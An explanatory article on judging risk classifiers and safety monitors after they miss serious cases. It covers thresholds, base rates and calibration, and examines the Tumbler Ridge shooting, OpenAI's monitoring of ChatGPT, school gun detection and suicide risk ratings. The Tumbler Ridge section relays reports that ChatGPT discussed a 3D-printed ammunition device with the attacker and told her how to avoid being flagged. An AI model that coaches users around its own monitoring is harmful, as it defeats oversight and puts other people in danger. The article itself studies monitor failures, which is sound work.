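# Judging a risk classifier or safety monitor after it misses a serious case

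## Risk labels, thresholds and rare outcomes

A risk classifier uses information about a case to estimate how likely that case is to turn out badly. Hospitals use classifiers to pick out patients who need surgery or closer watching. Police forces and child-protection agencies use them to decide which reports to follow up first, and companies that run chatbots use them to find the few conversations in which somebody may be in danger. People usually call a classifier a monitor when it runs continuously over a stream of activity, such as chatbot conversations.

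Any risk classifier or safety monitor will eventually give a low-risk label to a case that turns out to be serious. This is called a false negative, or a miss. A classifier that performs exactly as its makers promised will still produce misses, so a miss alone may not mean the system failed. Telling an expected miss from a sign of a fault takes several measures, and people who use different ones can easily misunderstand each other.

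### From a score to a label

Most classifiers first produce a number, the risk score, which is best read, where possible, as the probability of a serious outcome within a stated period. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, give two medical examples. British family doctors use QRISK3 to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and CRASH estimates the risk of death or severe disability six months after a brain injury. For one hypothetical 54-year-old, CRASH gives a risk of 59%, with an uncertainty interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. The estimate has an interval because the developers worked from one sample of patients, and another sample would have given them a somewhat different formula. The score is therefore uncertain even before anyone attaches a label to it.

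The label comes from a threshold. Cases that score at or above it go into the high-risk group and cases that score below it go into the low-risk group (with two thresholds there is a medium group as well). Two measures describe how well the resulting labels match what happens later:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of serious cases that the system flags as high-risk. One minus sensitivity is the miss rate.
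- *Specificity* is the share of harmless cases that the system leaves unflagged.

Moving the threshold trades missed cases against false alarms. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) shows this with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Every row below uses the same model and the same patients, 41% of whom had cancer.

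| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of low-risk labels that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 98% | 61% | 2% |
| 10% | 97% | 70% | 3% |
| 20% | 93% | 80% | 6% |
| 31% | 88% | 85% | 9% |
| 50% | 76% | 90% | 15% |

Wynants and colleagues conclude that a risk model's sensitivity is defined only at a given threshold. They add that no threshold eliminates both false negatives and false positives, even for ADNEX, a model that separates cancers from benign tumours unusually well.

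The table also shows that "low risk" means little without the threshold behind it. A woman whose score is 30% is high-risk in the third row and low-risk in the fourth, though only the threshold has changed. Among 100 women with that score, about 30 have cancer. *The case against categorical risk estimates*, an article in the journal *Behavioral Sciences & the Law*, makes the same criticism of the instruments that forensic psychologists use on offenders. Judges and practitioners prefer categories to numbers, yet there is no agreement on what level of risk a category such as "high risk" stands for. Whoever sets a threshold also makes a value judgement, knowingly or not, about how bad each kind of error is, and the article adds that a category hides this judgement.

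### One system, two descriptions

Serious outcomes are usually much rarer than cancer among women awaiting surgery for an ovarian tumour, and rarity changes what the labels mean. Suppose a monitor with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity screens 100,000 cases, of which 100 are serious. It flags 80 of the serious cases and misses 20. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 99,900 harmless cases, which is 4,995, and does not flag the other 94,905.

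| | Serious | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 4,995 | 5,075 |
| Labelled low-risk | 20 | 94,905 | 94,925 |
| All | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The 94,925 cases in the second row are the low-risk pool. Every basic measure is one number in this table divided by another:

| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | serious cases ÷ all cases | 100 ÷ 100,000 = 0.1% |
| Sensitivity | serious cases flagged ÷ all serious cases | 80 ÷ 100 = 80% |
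| Specificity | harmless cases unflagged ÷ all harmless cases | 94,905 ÷ 99,900 = 95% |
| False omission rate | serious cases labelled low-risk ÷ all cases labelled low-risk | 20 ÷ 94,925 = 0.021% |
| Positive predictive value | serious cases flagged ÷ all cases flagged | 80 ÷ 5,075 = 1.6% |

A base rate of one in a thousand is realistic for a monitor of this kind. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that around 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It warned that such rare events are hard to measure and that its figures might change substantially.

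Of the 94,925 cases the monitor labeled low-risk, 20 turned out to be serious, or about 2 in every 10,000. The monitor's operator can truthfully report that 99.98% of its low-risk labels were right. A critic can also truthfully report that the monitor missed one serious case in five, because there were 100 serious cases in total and those 20 were among them.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, distinguish sensitivity from predictive values by their direction in time. Sensitivity works backward from the outcome, which nobody knows when the system assigns the label. Predictive values work forward from the label, as does the false omission rate, which is one minus the negative predictive value. The forward-looking figure is useful to someone who has just received a low-risk label, while sensitivity is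 useful for judging how much of the harm the monitor catches. Neither figure alone settles whether the system failed, though after a miss people may be tempted to quote only the one that suits them.

The operator's 99.98% is also less impressive than it sounds, because serious cases are rare. A case drawn at random has a 10 in 10,000 chance of being serious, and a low-risk label reduces that to about 2 in 10,000. That is a real reduction, by a factor of nearly five, but labelling every case low-risk would already be right 99.9% of the time. Overall accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is an even worse guide. The monitor labels 94,985 of 100,000 cases correctly, or 95%, so it scores lower than labelling every case low-risk, which would catch no serious cases. Van Calster and colleagues point out that high accuracy gets easier to achieve this way as the outcome gets rarer. *Linguistically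 Communicating Uncertainty in Patient-Facing Risk Prediction Models* (2024) raises a related concern about a heart-disease model that was right on 92% of its test records. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, but telling an at-risk person that their risk is low is worse than the opposite mistake.

### What the base rate does

The false omission rate depends on three things, and only two of them belong to the monitor:

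False omission rate = (1 − sensitivity) × base rate ÷ [(1 − sensitivity) × base rate + specificity × (1 − base rate)]

With the numbers above, this is 0.2 × 0.001 ÷ (0.2 × 0.001 + 0.95 × 0.999), which again gives 0.021%. When the outcome is rare, the first term in the brackets hardly matters, and the false omission rate is close to the base rate multiplied by (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity. For this monitor the multiplier is about 0.21. If the number of serious cases doubled to 200 and the monitor kept its sensitivity and specificity, it would miss 40 of them, and the false omission rate would double to about 4 in 10,000. The increase would be due entirely to serious cases becoming more common.

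This is why textbooks treat sensitivity and specificity as properties of the test, while predictive values also depend on the population tested. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes sensitivity and specificity as stable for practical purposes, but notes that they can also vary with the population.

In one set of patients, ADNEX missed the same number of cases as the imaginary monitor. Van Calster and colleagues report results for 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. At a threshold of 10%, the model put 316 women in the low-risk group, and 20 of them had cancer. Its sensitivity was 95%, compared with the monitor's 80%. But 6.3% of the women it labelled low-risk had cancer, which is about 300 times the rate of serious cases among those the monitor labelled low-risk. Nearly all of that gap comes from the base rate, which was 49% among the women and 0.1%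 in the monitor's cases. To interpret any number of misses, even one, a reader needs to know how many serious cases there were and how many low-risk labels the system gave out.

The monitor flags 62 harmless cases for every serious one it catches, even though it leaves 95% of harmless cases unflagged, because harmless cases far outnumber serious ones. OpenAI explains its own difficulty by comparing it to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If such a test had 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity and were given to a million people, it would flag 99 of the 100 who are ill and 9,999 who are well. Reducing misses with the same scores requires lowering the threshold, and most of the extra flags will fall on harmless cases.

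### Ranking cases and getting the level right

Everything so far has concerned labels. The scores underneath can be good or bad in two separate ways.

*Discrimination* is how well the scores rank serious cases above harmless ones, regardless of the scores' absolute values. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen serious case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5 on average.

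A system is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies for every score it gives. For example, about 1% of the cases it scores at 1% turn out to be serious.

A small example shows that a system can have either without the other. Of 1,000 cases, 900 look ordinary and 100 look worrying. Of the ordinary cases, 9 turn out to be serious, as do 30 of the worrying ones. Three systems score the cases, and each flags any case it scores at 5% or more.

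| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the 900 ordinary cases (1% serious) | 1% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| Score for the 100 worrying cases (30% serious) | 30% | 3% | 3.9% |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| Calibrated? | yes | no | yes |
| Serious cases flagged, out of 39 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

System B is System A with every score divided by ten. The cases stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change, but the scores are all far too low and none reaches the threshold. System C gives every case the overall base rate of 3.9% (39 in 1,000). It is perfectly calibrated, since 3.9% of the cases turn out to be serious, but it can't distinguish serious cases from the rest.

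B and C both miss all 39 serious cases, but they need different repairs. Multiplying B's scores by ten, or dividing its threshold by ten, makes it flag the same cases as A. Neither change helps C, because it lacks information that separates the two kinds of case. A has neither problem and still misses 9 of the serious cases.

Real models show milder versions of B. Among the 894 women, ADNEX had a very good AUROC of 0.91, but the number with cancer was 23% higher than the sum of the model's probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but women at extremely high risk would fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. Models can also overestimate risk. *Calibration*, by Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), compares two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk tested on 2 million British patients. Their AUROCs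 were almost the same, 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. At a threshold of 20%, though, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while NICE Framingham would select 206 because its scores were too high.

A good AUROC, which developers often lead with, does not show that outcomes given a 1% score happen about 1% of the time. Checking that requires comparing scores with outcomes over many cases.

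### Why "low risk" does not mean "safe"

System A assigns an ordinary case a 1% risk, and System C assigns the same case 3.9%. Both systems are calibrated. A's figure is the share of ordinary cases that turn out serious, and C's is the share of all cases that do. A is more useful because it uses more information, but neither figure is a property that one could find by inspecting the case.

In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2014) separates accounts of probability that attach it to groups from accounts that attach it to individuals, and tries to get from each to the other. He finds no fully satisfactory way to use group probabilities to say what one person's risk is. He does better starting from individuals, but the resulting values hold only relative to a stated body of information, and usually nobody can compute them. He still thinks people can use the idea of individual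 risk in practice if they know its pitfalls.

In practice, a monitor's "low risk" label should be read as a claim about a group of cases. It means that few of the cases the system rates similarly turn out to be serious, which people can check only by counting outcomes across many such cases. The label still allows for some serious cases. At a false omission rate of 2 in 10,000, there would be about 20 among nearly 95,000 cases labelled low risk.

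Calling something "safe" involves a judgement about what risk is tolerable, which no count of outcomes can supply. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write technical standards, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. What is tolerable depends on the current values of society. The guide warns that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. It therefore tells drafters to avoid the word as a description where it adds nothing, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

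In the stronger, everyday sense of "safe", a single serious case shows that the label was false. An organisation that displays a score below the threshold as "safe" or "no concern" on a caseworker's screen is making a claim about each case, and that claim will be false in about 20 of every 100,000 cases even when the monitor works exactly as specified.

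## What counts as a miss, and where in the system it happened

After a tragedy, people tend to agree that somebody missed something but disagree about what. A parent may mean that nobody stopped an attack, while an engineer may mean that the classifier's score fell below a certain threshold. Both can be right about the same case, but only the engineer's statement describes what the classifier did.

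### What to settle before the outcome is known

Nobody can say whether a real case was a miss unless the operator settled four things before anyone knew how the case would end.

Whether a case counts as a miss depends partly on what the system predicts. If a patient with a low QRISK3 score dies of cancer, the death is not a miss, because QRISK3 predicts only cardiovascular disease. Software that searches video for guns is even narrower in scope, detecting only whether a gun is visible in the picture.

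The operator also needs to set the period within which an event counts as a miss. QRISK3 estimates risk over ten years, so a heart attack in the eleventh year is not a miss. Conversation monitors often use a term such as "imminent", which does not specify a number of days.

Whether a score counts as a miss also depends on the information it was based on. A score computed on Monday cannot reflect a message sent on Tuesday, but if the monitor scores every new message, Tuesday's score is the one to judge.

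Finally, the operator should have written down what the label was meant to trigger. In some systems a low label closes the case, and in others it only moves the case down a queue. If a flag was supposed to get a case read the same day, an unflagged case that turns serious on the third day is a miss. If flags only selected cases for a monthly audit, a flag would not have helped the person involved.

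Suppose an operator never fixed the period a monitor's predictions cover, and a person the monitor didn't flag attacks somebody 240 days later. The operator can say that the monitor only covered the next 30 days, while a critic can say that any sensible monitor covers a year. Neither is lying, but both chose the period after seeing the result. Extending the period from 30 days to a year also adds serious cases to the same 100,000 and probably lowers sensitivity, because more distant events are harder to predict.

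### Six places where a serious case can be lost

The monitor from the previous section receives 100 serious cases and flags 80 of them. Suppose that 125 serious cases occurred among the people it was meant to cover, that 25 never reached it, and that people have to act on its flags. The figures for reviewers and responders below are invented as well.

| Where serious cases were lost | Lost | Remaining |
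|---|---|---|
| Never reached the monitor | 25 | 100 |
| Reached it, but it raised no flag (input, score or threshold) | 20 | 80 |
| A reviewer set the flag aside | 20 | 60 |
| The flag led to no effective action | 15 | 45 |

The classifier's sensitivity is still 80%, but the whole system dealt with only 45 of 125 serious cases, or 36%. The classifier missed just 20 of the 80 cases that were lost. If it had caught every serious case it received, and reviewers and responders had kept their success rates of 75% each, the total would have risen from 45 to about 56. So an investigator who starts by retraining the classifier may leave most of the losses unaddressed.

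**The case never reached the system.** The operator searches its logs for the person, account or camera and finds no score. Mother Jones (2026) described a possible gap of this kind at OpenAI. More than 9 million people use ChatGPT under business plans whose terms mostly keep the content of chats from the company, and an industry source called this area "a total blind spot". A miss like this counts against whoever decided what the system would cover. It doesn't lower the classifier's measured sensitivity, because that figure includes only cases the classifier scored.

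**The input was wrong or incomplete.** The log contains a score, but it was based on false, outdated or partial information. The operator can test this by correcting the input and rerunning the same version of the model. If the new score crosses the threshold, the input explains the miss. Whoever collected the data is then usually at fault, but the model's designers are at fault if gaps are common and they let the model treat a blank field as a sign of low risk.

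**The score was too low.** The input was right, but the model gave the case a lower risk than such cases deserve. Of the six, only this one is clear evidence against the classifier. It is also the hardest to establish from one case, because some cases that truly carry a 1% risk turn out serious, so the evidence has to come from many cases with similar information. For example, nobody could have detected from a single case that System B in the previous section was giving a score of 3% to cases of which 30% turned out serious.

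**The threshold was above the score.** System A correctly scored the same worrying cases at 30%. If its operator had set the threshold at 40%, it would have flagged none of the 30 serious cases among them, even though the scores were right. To judge this kind of miss, a reviewer needs the logged score, the threshold in force that day and the reason given for it. A score below the threshold doesn't show that the threshold was wrong, because every unflagged case has one. The threshold is at fault only if it was too high given how bad the operator considered misses and false alarms to be, and then the people who chose it are responsible.

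**A human reviewer set the flag aside.** The classifier flagged the case, so it did not miss it. An investigator needs to know when the classifier flagged the case, what the reviewer saw, which rule they applied and what reason they recorded. The classifier may still have contributed to the error. This monitor flags 62 harmless cases for every serious one, and a reviewer who has rightly dismissed sixty flags in a row may dismiss the next one too quickly. If reviewers dismiss more of the serious cases on busy days, that would suggest the false flags are contributing.

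**The flag led to no effective action.** Somebody passed the case on, but the warning arrived late, the police visited and left, or a ban did not hold. The records that would show this often belong to another organisation. The investigator also has to judge whether a better response would have changed the outcome, which cannot be determined from logs.

A company that sells a classifier has an interest in defining "the system" as the model alone, while people who suffered the harm have reason to include all six stages. The narrow definition is right for deciding whether to repair the model, and the wide one is right for deciding whether an organisation failed the people it had promised to protect.

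### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. She killed her mother and half-brother at home, and five students and a teacher at the secondary school (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Later that month, it became public that OpenAI's misuse-scanning systems had detected her ChatGPT account in June 2025 (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*).

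In a letter of 26 February to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system detected the account and that human reviewers then had to decide whether it broke the usage policy and whether to refer it to law enforcement. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it because, from what the company could see at the time, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

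If that account is right, the classifier flagged this case in June 2025, so any miss happened at human review, which used a second threshold, written in words. The attack came eight months after the ban. Without a stated period, someone who reads "imminent" as a matter of days could say that nothing that happened later contradicts the June decision, but someone who expected the review to catch a person on the way to violence would call it a miss.

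O'Leary added that OpenAI would refer the same account today under its revised referral criteria. This is some evidence that the old criteria caused the miss, rather than a careless reading of the chats. But the claim is the company's own, made with hindsight after the attack.

The people suing OpenAI give a different account. The families of seven victims sued in April 2026, and thirty more complaints followed on 2 September. Bond reported that the plaintiffs allege OpenAI's investigations team judged the chats a credible threat of gun violence against real people and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force. They also allege that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the recommendation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was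 involved in the original decision and denied that political or public relations factors played any part.

British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September and also alleges that OpenAI's management rejected its reviewers' advice. None of the allegations had been proven or tested in court when Weichel (2026) reported on the suit in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*. Press reports partly match both versions. According to Mother Jones, a group of staff debated whether to notify the police, and company leaders decided the case fell short of the threshold.

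These versions place the miss at different points in the system. OpenAI says it applied its referral criteria and the case did not meet them, so the fix would be better criteria. If the plaintiffs are right, the reviewers recognised the danger and management blocked the response, so rewriting the criteria would not fix the problem. Neither version places the miss in the automated system. In a letter quoted by Energeticcity.ca (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised that OpenAI "did not alert law enforcement", but both sides already accept this, so his apology does not settle which version is right.

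Two kinds of record could decide between them: the chat logs, for what the reviewers had in front of them, and OpenAI's internal review files, for who recommended what. Much of the litigation has been about access to such records:

- OpenAI refused British Columbia's request for the logs, as Weichel reported.
- The province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and the company asked a court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).
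- British Columbia argued in November that the lawsuit should stay in California because the most important evidence, the logs and the review records, is in the United States. Capriel (2026), in *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*, reported that argument.
- On 3 December the federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's three grounds for secrecy: the Canadian police investigation, a US law on stored communications and privacy in British Columbia.

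According to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026), Corley ordered the parties to file the complaints publicly on 8 December, redacting only one name and any working instructions for making weapons. The full logs will take longer because the parties first have to propose redactions. So in early December 2026 the public still could not check what OpenAI's reviewers had read, and even the full logs would not show who made the decision.

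OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss all 41 lawsuits. It argues that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots, and that it had no duty to warn the police (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, compares OpenAI to psychotherapists, who have a duty in California to protect people their patients threaten. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. A ruling on these points would settle who owed what to whom, but it would not show where in the system the miss happened, because a bad rule can cause a miss without the company breaking any law.

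Van Rootselaar's second account may be better evidence about the automated systems than the June decision, which has drawn most of the anger. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI has a system for spotting people who return after a ban, but that the company discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public. That is a miss by the repeat-offender detector, but it is less clear whether the violence monitor also missed the account. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026) relays magazine reports that in the months before the attack ChatGPT discussed a 3D-printed ammunition device with her and told her how to avoid being flagged. If some of those exchanges took place on the second account, the monitor may never have scored them, it may have scored them too low, perhaps because she had disguised them, or its threshold may have been too high.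 It is less likely that a reviewer set aside a flag, because OpenAI stated that it did not know of the account. The scores for the second account, if OpenAI kept any, would help narrow down these explanations, so they are the records to ask for when judging the classifier.

It is also uncertain what a referral would have achieved. British Columbia asserts in its complaint that one phone call to the RCMP "could have prevented the tragedy". Mother Jones is more doubtful. Police had gone to the home in 2023 after Van Rootselaar started a fire, and at one point they confiscated guns there and later returned them, though authorities say she used other guns in the attack. OpenAI's reviewers probably had little information beyond what she typed, so an officer who knew this history might have taken a report from OpenAI more seriously than OpenAI took the chats. Or the report, like the earlier warnings,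 might have led to nothing lasting.

### Antioch High School

In January 2025 a student at Antioch High School in Nashville opened fire in the cafeteria, killing another student and then himself. The school's gun-detection software, made by Omnilert, raised no alarm over his gun. The software was running on some of the school's security cameras under a two-year contract with the school district, which Gizmodo reported was worth $1 million.

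Everyone involved seems to agree that the cameras had no usable view of the weapon, but their descriptions of the problem point to different stages of the system.

Omnilert says the gun never appeared on a camera running its software. In a statement to WPLN News, the company said the district had put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras, including one in the cafeteria that pointed at a different part of the room. It also understood that the student had kept the gun hidden until he started shooting. If so, the classifier never received an image of the gun, and responsibility for the miss lies with whoever chose the cameras, which Omnilert says was the district.

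The district told WPLN News that the shooter was too far away from the cameras. That could mean that no camera captured the gun, or that the gun was in the frame but too small to recognise. In the second case the classifier did receive an input, though a poor one, and it matters whether Omnilert had told the district how far away its software could recognise a gun. CNN also raised the possibility that the student did not brandish the gun long enough to trigger an alert. If the software waits until it has detected a gun in several frames before it alerts, that threshold may explain why a gun visible for a second raised no alarm.

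Omnilert's one piece of evidence for its version is that the same cafeteria camera later raised an alert when police officers drew their guns. This shows that the software was running and could recognise some guns through that camera, but not that it would have recognised the student's gun from where he stood. The camera's recording would be much better evidence, because anyone could check whether the gun appears in it and run the software on those frames. If the gun never appears, someone could stand where he stood with a replica to find out what the camera captures.

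Omnilert and the district both have something to lose, because a survivor, Antonyous Henin, is suing Omnilert, and the district is responsible for where the software was installed. Since the shooting, the district has put the software on more cameras and added a second detection system. These changes would help whether the camera was pointing the wrong way or was too far away, so they don't show which explanation the district believes.

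The case also shows why an operator should write down the prediction in advance. If the prediction was that the software would recognise a gun in plain view of a camera it was monitoring, then on Omnilert's account it missed nothing. But students and parents could reasonably have understood that the school had a system to warn them of a gunman, and by that standard it missed one. Henin's lawyer alleges that Omnilert changed the marketing on its website after the shooting, so it would be worth establishing what the company promised before January 2025, as well as what was in the camera's view.

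### When no stage failed

Sometimes an investigator goes through all six stages and finds nothing wrong. The case reached the system with correct input, its score matched how often such cases turn out to be serious, and the operator could defend the threshold. Since there was no flag, reviewers and responders had nothing to act on. This happened with the nine serious cases that System A scored at 1%, where the risk was low given everything anyone could have known.

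Critics have good reason to distrust this category. An operator can put any miss in it by saying that nobody could have known, and usually holds the records that would prove otherwise. Unless some finding could remove a case from the category, operators can use it to excuse any miss.

OpenAI makes a similar claim about another attack, the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. The company argues that it could not have known what the shooter planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. But Mother Jones, drawing on chat logs that a Tallahassee television station obtained, reported that the alleged shooter had written to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, asked what happens legally to school shooters, and asked when the student union was busiest. Three minutes before the shooting began, he asked how to take the safety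 off a shotgun.

These messages do not disprove OpenAI's claim that it did not know. Many people ask each of those questions for harmless reasons, and the one about the shotgun probably came too late for anyone to act on it. But the messages were on OpenAI's own servers, so saying it did not know is not enough. To support the claim, the company would have to show how many other users had written a similar combination of messages by the same date, and how few of them went on to hurt anyone.

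So the category withstands the objection only if an operator has to show that a case belongs in it. The operator should produce dated records of the information it had when it scored the case, and show that the input was correct and that the label followed from the score. It should then count the outcomes of other cases that looked the same at the time. If the operator says that such cases carry a 1% risk but 5% of them turned out to be serious, the score was too low, and the miss should be attributed to the classifier.

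"Knowable" also needs a limit. As Dawid points out, a risk holds only relative to a stated body of information, and an operator could state that body very narrowly. It might include only what the monitor took in, or also what the operator could have obtained lawfully and at reasonable cost, or everything anyone knew. The narrowest version lets an operator excuse itself by collecting less. Under the widest, almost nothing is unknowable, because a relative or a police officer often knew something alarming. The middle version seems the fairest test of an operator. There would still be cases like Tumbler Ridge, where the police knew about the fire and the guns, OpenAI knew about the chats, and each might have judged the risk reasonably from its part of the facts.

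If the records are missing, the accurate entry is "stage unknown". A company that deletes its scores after thirty days, whether to protect privacy or to save money, can't show that a case from last spring was low risk, and it shouldn't get the benefit of the doubt.

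## How many misses a sound system should produce

System A gave each of 900 ordinary cases a 1% risk of being serious, and nine turned out to be serious. Nobody could have known in advance which nine, but the number was roughly predictable, because 1% of 900 is 9. Before any misses come to light, the operator of any calibrated system can use the same calculation to estimate how many to expect.

### Adding up the low scores

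If a system is calibrated, then among n cases with a score of p, about n × p turn out serious. Adding up those numbers for every score below the threshold gives the expected number of misses:

Expected misses = sum of all scores in the low-risk pool = size of the pool × average score in it

The monitor that screens 100,000 cases leaves 94,925 of them in its low-risk pool. With invented scores, that pool might look like this:

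| Score | Cases | Expected misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 70,000 | 7 |
| 0.04% | 20,000 | 8 |
| 0.1% | 4,925 | 5 |
| All | 94,925 | 20 |

The monitor missed 20 serious cases, which is the number its scores implied. Seven of the expected misses are in the top row, where the monitor gave 70,000 cases a risk of one in 10,000. Each of these confident misses looks terrible on its own because the score was far below the threshold, but about seven of them are part of the monitor's normal performance.

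The actual count will vary by chance. If the cases are unrelated, about 19 batches in 20 will contain between 12 and 29 misses. Connected cases, such as copycat attacks, leave the expected number at 20 but make the count vary more. The chance of a batch of unrelated cases containing no misses is one in 500 million, so an operator who reports none has probably failed to find them.

The expected number of misses also grows with use, even if the monitor's quality stays the same. A monitor that screened 100,000 such cases a day would miss about 7,300 serious ones a year.

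The threshold and the size of the pool are enough to calculate a ceiling on expected misses. Every score in the pool is below the threshold, so the expected misses must be fewer than the threshold multiplied by the size of the pool. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, a threshold of 10% and a pool of 316 women give a ceiling of about 32. Twenty of the 316 women had cancer. A hospital that adopts the 10% threshold accepts that some of the women it labels low-risk will have cancer.

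Systems B and C both missed all 39 serious cases. System B's scores add up to only 3.9, so it missed ten times as many cases as it predicted. System C's scores add up to exactly 39, even though it was useless for finding the serious cases. It is therefore not enough for an operator to say that this many misses were expected. A sound system also has to separate serious cases from harmless ones about as well as the available information allows.

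### When most of the harm comes from the low-risk group

A system can rank cases well and still leave most of the serious ones in its low-risk pool. This depends on how large the pool is and how much more often the flagged cases turn out serious. If s is the share of cases rated low, and flagged cases turn out serious k times as often as low-rated ones, then:

Share of serious cases that were rated low = s ÷ [s + (1 − s) × k]

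| Rate among flagged cases, compared with low-rated ones | 50% of cases rated low | 83% rated low | 95% rated low | 99% rated low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times as high | 20% | 55% | 83% | 96% |
| 10 times as high | 9% | 33% | 66% | 91% |
| 75 times as high | 1% | 6% | 20% | 57% |

The bottom row shows the imaginary monitor. Its flagged cases turn out serious about 75 times as often as the rest, so it misses only 20% of the serious cases even though it rates 95% of all cases low. Few tools that predict human behaviour separate people nearly as sharply. If the cases a tool flags turn out serious four times as often as the rest, and it rates 83% of people low, it will miss more than half of the serious cases even if every probability it states is correct.

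If flagged cases cause k times as much harm on average as low-rated ones, low-rated cases account for most of the harm whenever k is less than the number of low-rated cases divided by the number of flagged ones. That ratio is 4.9 when 83% of cases are rated low, and 99 when 99% are.

### Suicide among patients rated lower-risk

Psychiatry has some of the best evidence on this problem because researchers have followed patients rated for suicide risk for decades. *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients* (Large, Kaneson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 37 studies covering 53 samples and 315,309 people, of whom 3,114 died by suicide. The people studied were psychiatric patients or had been assessed after harming themselves. Each study used a combination of at least two risk factors, such as an earlier attempt and a depressed mood, to define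 a high-risk group, then counted suicides in that group and among everyone else.

The odds of suicide were 4.84 times as high in the high-risk groups as in the lower-risk groups (95% confidence interval 3.79 to 6.20). Over an average of about five years, 5.5% of high-risk patients died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of lower-risk patients. The ratings were therefore informative, but their pooled sensitivity was 56%, so about 44% of the suicides happened in the lower-risk groups.

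It is easier to see how both can be true in an imaginary clinic with 10,000 patients, 200 of whom will die by suicide. This uses the pooled sensitivity of 56% and the pooled specificity of 79%:

| | Patients | Suicides | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 2,170 | 112 | 5.2% |
| Lower-risk | 7,830 | 88 | 1.1% |

The lower-risk patients are much safer individually, but there are so many of them that they account for 88 of the 200 deaths. If the clinic had given each of them a score of 1.1%, it would have expected 88 deaths among them.

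The pooled figures are uncertain. Odds ratios in the individual samples ranged from about 1, where the rating is uninformative, to 37, and Large and colleagues could not explain most of the variation. They also found signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished, and correcting for this lowered the pooled odds ratio to 3.18. Studies published since 2000 did no better than older ones.

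Asking patients about suicidal thoughts can still miss most of those who later die by suicide. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies that recorded whether people had expressed such thoughts before some of them died by suicide. The sensitivity was 41%, so about 60% of those who died had not expressed suicidal thoughts at the earlier assessment. Not all of them had denied having such thoughts, because the group can include patients whose notes simply recorded none. Those who did deny them were not necessarily hiding something. In the studies that followed a group forward in time, the average follow-up was nine years, and patients who truthfully said no could have developed suicidal thoughts long before it ended.

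McHugh and colleagues also found the effect of group size in their data. Suicidal thoughts were about as strongly associated with suicide among psychiatric patients (an odds ratio of 3.23) as among people in primary care, the military and other non-psychiatric settings (3.86). But sensitivity was 46% among the psychiatric patients and 22% elsewhere. A much smaller share of people outside psychiatry expressed suicidal thoughts, so a larger share of the deaths came from the large group who had not.

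The UK's National Confidential Inquiry into Suicide and Safety in Mental Health asks clinicians about patients who have died. It has reported for many years that, in most cases, the clinicians had judged the immediate risk low or absent at the last contact. This figure covers only patients who died, so it doesn't prove that clinicians are bad at judging risk, though newspapers can easily read it that way. To judge the clinicians, one would also need to know how many living patients they rated low. Clinicians usually don't attach a probability to a "low" rating, so nobody can add up the ratings to work out how many deaths to expect.

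### Whether a category should decide care

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, tells clinicians in its 2022 guideline on self-harm, NG225, not to use risk scales or ratings of low, medium and high to predict suicide, or to decide who gets treatment and who goes home. NHS England gives the same advice in its 2025 guidance, *Staying safe from suicide*, and asks clinicians to work out with each patient what makes that person unsafe and what would help.

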